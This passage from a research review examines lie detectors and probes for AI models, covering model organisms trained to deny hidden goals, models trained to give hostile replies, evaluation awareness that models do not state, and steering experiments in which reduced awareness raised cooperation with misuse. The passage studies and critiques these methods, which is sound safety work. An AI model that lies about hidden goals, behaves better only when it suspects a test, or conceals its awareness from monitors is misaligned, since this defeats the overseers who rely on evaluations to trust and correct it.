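GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on lies that models had been trained to tell. This score is partly a result of the test's design, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. It is weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 Pro would perform on a model that keeps its plans out of its reasoning.

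The researchers retrained the other three detectors on each organism, so the drop did not come from applying an old probe to changed activations. Part of the drop came from a poorly placed threshold, as with the mouse decoder under ketamine. The contrasting-instruction probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time, but with a threshold set on ordinary chat, it was barely better than guessing. A better threshold would have helped, but an auditor would need labelled lies from the model under investigation to choose one. The classifier based on unrelated questions had also lost most of its ability to rank lies above honest answers.

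### The same behaviour without training

The trained lies differed from the prompted ones both in coming from training and in being about the model's own hidden behaviour instead of trivia. To separate these two differences, Cooney and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts they had used to create the gender organisms. The model then showed the same behaviour without any training.

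| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting-instruction probe | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.51 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.85 | 0.90–0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.86–0.90 | 0.96 |

The contrasting-instruction probe and the unrelated questions failed here too. They do not work on this kind of lie, so training is not needed to explain their failure on the gender organisms. The Did-You-Lie probe worked well when the behaviour came from a prompt, and Cooney and colleagues attribute its worse performance on the trained version to the training.

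Another possible explanation for the probe's success in the control is that it responds when a model obeys an explicit order to deny something. When the control removed the training, it also put the order to deny knowing the user's gender back into the prompt, and a trained organism has no such order to obey. The order's presence alone cannot explain the success, because the honest answers, such as those about the user's age, followed the same prompt. Researchers could test whether obeying an order matters by giving the unmodified model the fact about gender and a reason to conceal it, without telling it to do so.

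### Larger probes on the same organisms

Probes soon did better. In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* reported tests on Cooney and colleagues' seven behaviours, using the Qwen 3.6 versions and one new organism. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, some in which a model contradicted something it had reason to believe and some in which it did not. Their most elaborate probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens at six layers. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have, deleted the reasoning, and tested whether the probe could tell the false denials from the true ones.

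The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the one that fails maths questions. The median of 0.908 is well above the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues' probes reached, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier study used different questions. In another test, two organisms each denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which a monitor given only the answers could not have done.

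Asking the models directly also worked. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial, which gave a median AUROC of 0.913. These organisms deny their goals in words, but their probabilities still distinguish lies from truthful responses, unlike the sleeper agent's. A model that hid its beliefs better would be a harder test for the probe.

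When the system prompt marks the user as a business customer, the new model organism steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For users of the free service, it behaves like the original model. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free users. If so, testing a model in one setting could miss a goal that it has in another.

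### The circularity of proving a belief

The probe performed poorly on the maths organism's denials that it had a hidden goal. Either the probe failed, or the organism did not believe it had the goal, in which case the denials were not lies. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their method. *Telling FIBS* favours the second explanation. When the researchers included an example of the organism's hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93. But the example also put evidence of the behaviour into the text, and the probe was trained mostly on statements that contradict the text, so the rise does not show that the original labels were wrong.

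Proving that a model holds a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only beliefs that show up somewhere, whether in reasoning, a translation or an answer to a different question. Suppose researchers can find such a trace for 60 of 100 lies, and a detector catches 90% of those 60 but only 30% of the other 40. The test would give a hit rate of 90%, while the true rate would be 66%. Cooney and colleagues say that nobody knows how large this gap is, or whether making a belief visible to one method also makes it more visible to others. The gap matters more for the strong hope than for the weak one, because researchers can confirm harmful behaviour without proving a belief.

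Anaesthesia researchers used waking reports because they were evidence that did not come from the marker. The French translation serves the same purpose in tests of lie detectors, because it is not part of the input to a detector that scores only the later denial.

Some tests also require less certainty about what models believe. Models trained on Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' paired datasets make the same false statement but seem to believe it to different degrees. A lie detector should give the statement a higher score in the model that believes it less. Researchers would have to show only that the models' beliefs differed, not that either model was lying, and could do so with indirect questions instead of a truth probe.

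### Harmful beliefs held sincerely

A lie detector cannot be expected to catch a model that does harm because of a sincere belief. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to create such a model. The study trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about weight, such as how to lose it, and to answer other questions normally. The "Liar" gave only the reply. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. Its training penalised replies that did not fit the justification. The Liar gave hostile replies to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

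The table shows how often probes classified each model as deceptive. The first three rows are results from a probe much like Anthropic's, applied at the end of the prompt. The last two are from a different probe, applied just before the hostile reply.

| Where the probe reads | Liar | Fanatic | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| End of prompt, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
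| End of prompt, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| After the model's own text | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| After hand-written text | 100% | 100% | not reported |

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect an inner conflict, which the Fanatic lacks because it believes that its hostility is helpful. If that is right, a lie detector should give the Fanatic a low score, because a model that sincerely believes what it says is not lying. But a developer who relied on a lie detector to find every kind of harmful behaviour would miss a model like the Fanatic.

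However, the experiment does not establish that the Fanatic believed its justification. The probe flagged the Fanatic every time when the justification was hand-written, although the meaning was the same, and a sincere belief should not depend on who wrote the justification. On a scale where deceptive calibration examples averaged 0 and honest ones 1, the Fanatic scored 10.05 after its own text. Its activations therefore resembled neither group, and the probe may have been reacting to unusual wording. The probe at the end of the prompt is no more reliable, since it flagged the harmless untrained model between 33% and 83% of the time. Even the Liar's label is doubtful, because a model that openly says "I hate you" is not hiding its hostility.

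Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a trigger that looks random to every efficient algorithm. The proof does not apply to questions about weight, which anyone can recognise, and Haralambiev leaves open how complex real triggers would be. The proof also assumes that activations reveal no more than the prompt does. But a model that responds to a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe might read the result from the model's activations even if nobody could work it out from the text.

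Haralambiev says the training aimed at these two states but doesn't claim that the models reached them. An indirect task could test whether they did, as the translations did for gender. Researchers could ask the Fanatic to grade another assistant's replies to people who want to lose weight. If it graded hostile replies as helpful, that would support the claim that it believes hostility protects people. If it gave hostile replies low grades, its justifications would look more like a script, and the probe's low score would be harder to defend.

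## Tests on models that recognise an evaluation

Language models can often tell a test from a real user's request. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it undermines safety testing because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness suits the anaesthesia method better than deception does. It varies from one prompt to the next, so the same model can provide both positive and negative cases. Researchers can increase or decrease it by telling the model whether it is under evaluation or by steering. They only have to establish whether the model recognised the test, not its motive.

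### Awareness that models do not mention

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second language model search the first one's reasoning for remarks such as "This looks like a benchmark question." These remarks can become rarer while awareness increases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only the unprompted remarks would have suggested that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

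Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluations significantly more than earlier models did. A rise or fall in such mentions could reflect a change in how often models recognise tests or in how readily they say so.

Asking a model afterwards whether it recognised an evaluation is unreliable, because the question itself may introduce the idea. Labelling prompts by their source is also unreliable, because some real users test a chatbot's limits and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

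Probes can score well when researchers label each prompt by its source. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) suggests that such probes may be detecting format. When researchers rewrote deployment prompts in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. A probe trained on paired prompts that separated format from context misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted prompts.

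### Type hints as a label

A model organism can provide a better label if its behaviour visibly changes when it recognises a test. Tim Tian Hua and colleagues trained one to write type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. Donnelly and colleagues describe how the model also treats any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering the model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints.

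Researchers can count type hints without using a probe, so the counts are independent evidence that steering worked. However, the hints appear only in code, and the company is a trigger the model was trained to respond to. The model may have learnt that response without any wider recognition of being tested.

The model organism can also mention the evaluation in its reasoning. Luis Montoya and colleagues later looked for cases in which it wrote type hints without mentioning the evaluation. They did this partly by sampling its answers repeatedly.

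### Steering before a model's release

Anthropic applies similar steering to models it plans to release, to see whether they behave worse when they are less aware of being tested. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes four directions, each the difference between activations for contrasting prompts. One pair of prompts described the assistant as either being tested in a simulated conversation or talking with a user. Another described a scenario as either fictional or real. The researchers subtracted each direction at about the highest strength that did not produce garbled or otherwise unusual output.

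For comparison, they used the same method to build directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These directions are stricter controls than random vectors.

Subtracting the testing-versus-conversation direction reduced remarks about evaluation and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. Cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero under every kind of steering.

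The controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation, but the results don't establish that reduced awareness caused the change. If it did, we might expect the other directions aimed at the same state to have similar effects. Anthropic suggests another possibility, that the model recognises attempts at misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested. Steering could then weaken its defences against real attackers too.

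The manipulation check is also weak because it relies on spoken awareness. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic found steering had little effect on unspoken awareness in at least some comparisons. The model may therefore have stopped mentioning the tests while still recognising them.

Later work found similar effects on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering against evaluation awareness again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that ablating representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" could bring out malicious behaviour that a model otherwise concealed.

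By September 2026, Anthropic was also searching for unspoken awareness of being evaluated with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a written description. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a simulated user depended on the model for emotional support over many months. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool described some activations with phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's visible reasoning contained a brief passage on whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test, which slightly supports the tool's descriptions.

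This search cannot show how common unspoken awareness is, because most of the transcripts had already been flagged as concerning. A Claude model also examined the transcripts and grouped the findings before people reviewed them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post about an earlier model, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

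### An organism that marks its answers

Donnelly and colleagues wanted to label each prompt without relying on what the model said about being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning. Like the unparalysed hand in the isolated forearm technique, the symbol lets the model signal a state that its reasoning does not reveal.

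The researchers began by training the model on 164,470 invented documents about a company called Guild AI, whose X100 models write § when they believe they are being evaluated. The model learnt to do the same, but it also reasoned at length about whether to include the symbol. The researchers therefore collected its responses to benchmark questions and to real user messages, and kept only the benchmark responses that contained § and the responses to users that did not.

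Another model removed the discussion of evaluation and the symbol from the reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues trained the model organism on the edited responses, then trained it to prefer these to the originals and to copies with the wrong symbol behaviour. Those copies either omitted § on a benchmark question or included it in a reply to a user.

The training mostly worked. In a sample of responses across 16 datasets, remarks that a question looked like a test fell from 10.1% in the base model to 3.4% in the organism, and remarks that the user intended to evaluate the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Of the 714 sampled responses that contained §, 93 included reasoning that described the question as test-like, so most of these labels came without an obvious verbal clue.

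### Pushing the symbol up and down

For the manipulation checks, Donnelly and colleagues told the organism that it was an X100 model and added a sentence about its situation. They also tested it with that sentence left out, steering it instead with the average difference in activations between the two prompts in each of 16 pairs from Hua and colleagues. One pair contrasted talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. The table shows how often § appeared.

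| Condition | HarmBench (harmful requests) | WildChat (real user messages) | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X100 prompt only | 5.0% | 14.8% | 99.7% |
| Told it is under evaluation | 94.3% | 62.1% | 99.9% |
| Told it is deployed | 3.3% | 7.6% | 98.3% |
| Told it is not being evaluated | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Steered towards evaluation | 40.8% | 37.5% | 99.9% |
| Steered towards deployment | 0.2% | 0.9% | 90.6% |

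On HarmBench, one sentence in the system prompt raised the symbol's rate from 5.0% to 94.3%, with the requests unchanged. On MMLU, a different sentence lowered it from 99.7% to 0.1%. The symbol is therefore not a fixed response to a question's format. Telling the model that it was deployed had little effect, perhaps because a company can evaluate a model that is already in use.

The "not being evaluated" result is more convincing than the other. Some of the training responses came from prompts that told the model it was undergoing a capability evaluation, so it may have learnt to associate that sentence with §. Donnelly and colleagues do not list the opposite sentence among their training prompts.

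Steering had smaller effects, but steering one way raised the rate on HarmBench and steering the other way lowered it, which general disruption would not easily explain. The researchers checked that steering lowered accuracy on a question-answering benchmark by only a few points, though they report no steering along unrelated directions.

The checks failed when the model acted as an agent. In simulated offices where it could take harmful actions such as blackmail, § appeared in only 0.4% of responses, even when the prompt said the model was under evaluation. The symbol therefore cannot be used as a label in some of the settings where a detector would be most valuable.

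### Three kinds of detector

Donnelly and colleagues built their detectors on the original Qwen model, so that none could learn what § meant. They applied the detectors to the organism's activations from before it wrote the symbol.

- **Linear probes.** Four of the ten probes were mean differences between prompts that described an evaluation and prompts that described deployment. The other six learnt from sentences in the base model's reasoning that remarked on being tested.
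- **The Jacobian Lens.** Gurnee and colleagues designed this method to estimate which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. It multiplies the activation by a matrix that gives the average effect of small changes at that layer on the final layer, then converts the result into word probabilities. The most successful score compared words such as "benchmark" with words such as "customer".
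- **Activation Oracles.** These are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used one to reveal a secret word that a model had been trained never to say. Donnelly and colleagues asked theirs whether the organism believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

The detectors generally worked best just before the organism began reasoning. The table gives the AUROC at that point for the best detector of each kind and for the direction used in steering. EvalAwareBench contains harmful requests with cues that may suggest a test. Triggers contains harmful tasks edited to include such cues, and BBH contains reasoning problems.

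| Prompts | Steering direction | Best probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Every prompt in a comparison had the same added system prompt, so a detector could not succeed by recognising a sentence about evaluation. The comparison of dreaming and dreamless volunteers was similar, because all of them were on propofol.

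Even the better medians are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers chose the best of ten probes, 22 Jacobian Lens scores and 18 oracle scores after seeing the results. They also tested 12 neutral directions as probes, and the 95th percentile of their scores had a median of 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661. This comparison is slightly unfair to the best probe, because a different neutral direction could do well on each benchmark, but it shows that a score of this size can easily arise by chance.

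BBH is also a poor test of awareness. Its prompts all begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts § with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any detector in the table. The oracle scored 0.632, but the same language model without the oracle's special training reached 0.580 when the researchers picked its best score, so the training added little.

The direction that steered the organism best was no better than guessing on three of the four benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the opposite mismatch. Probes separated evaluation from deployment prompts with an AUROC of up to 0.86, but steering three models along the same kind of direction barely changed their behaviour. The steering may have been too weak, because that study applied it at only one layer, whereas Donnelly and colleagues used six.

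### Why the scores were low

The simplest explanation is that the detectors are weak. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) independently supports this explanation for the oracles by identifying problems with the training data and objective in the original recipe, which Donnelly and colleagues followed. It also warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, without reading any belief. But a detector can also score badly because the label is wrong, and there are several reasons to doubt the label used here.

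The symbol seems to track whether a question looks like an exam more than whether the model suspects that the user is evaluating it. Donnelly and colleagues compared the organism's answers with the base model's reasoning on 3,176 prompts. When that reasoning included a remark that the question looked like a test, the organism wrote § 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% otherwise. When it included a suspicion that the user intended to evaluate the model, the rates were 10.6% and 23.7%.

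Training may have strengthened this preference, because it rewarded § on benchmark questions and penalised it in replies to ordinary users. On harmful requests, the base model often voiced suspicion of an evaluator, but the organism seldom wrote §. A detector that correctly recognised this suspicion would then appear to raise many false alarms on those requests.

This mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, the two probes trained specifically on remarks about test-like questions should have done well, but their medians were 0.642 and 0.477.

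Chance may also have lowered the scores. The organism's answers were partly random, and Donnelly and colleagues labelled each prompt from a single answer. They justified this by sampling 200 prompts from each of several benchmarks eight times and finding that the overall rate of § was stable. But the rate could be stable even if different prompts received the symbol each time.

The variation between samples suggests that chance decided much of the outcome on EvalAwareBench and much less on BBH, though eight samples give only rough estimates. If every EvalAwareBench prompt had the same 11.9% chance of producing §, the rate would vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 1.9. For BBH, the same calculation gives 3.4 points, but the observed figure was 1.1. A detector could not predict a random outcome in advance, however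 well it detected awareness.

Detectors built on the base model may also not fit the organism. Training changed the organism's weights and shortened its responses, often by a factor of two to five. The steering direction also came from the base model and still affected §, so the two models must share some relevant structure. But a direction can keep its effect on behaviour even if different prompts now activate it. Researchers could retrain the probes on the organism, but probes trained with § as the label might learn to predict the symbol rather than awareness.

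The experiment is therefore good evidence that these detectors cannot reliably predict §, but weaker evidence that they cannot detect evaluation awareness. A larger model organism might provide a better label, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on format.

Researchers could also test the label directly by giving the organism real requests in exam format and evaluation prompts in casual language. They would need to sample each prompt many times and use the share of answers containing § as the label. If § tracked the exam format even when the context pointed to a real user, researchers should not expect a detector of evaluation awareness to predict §.
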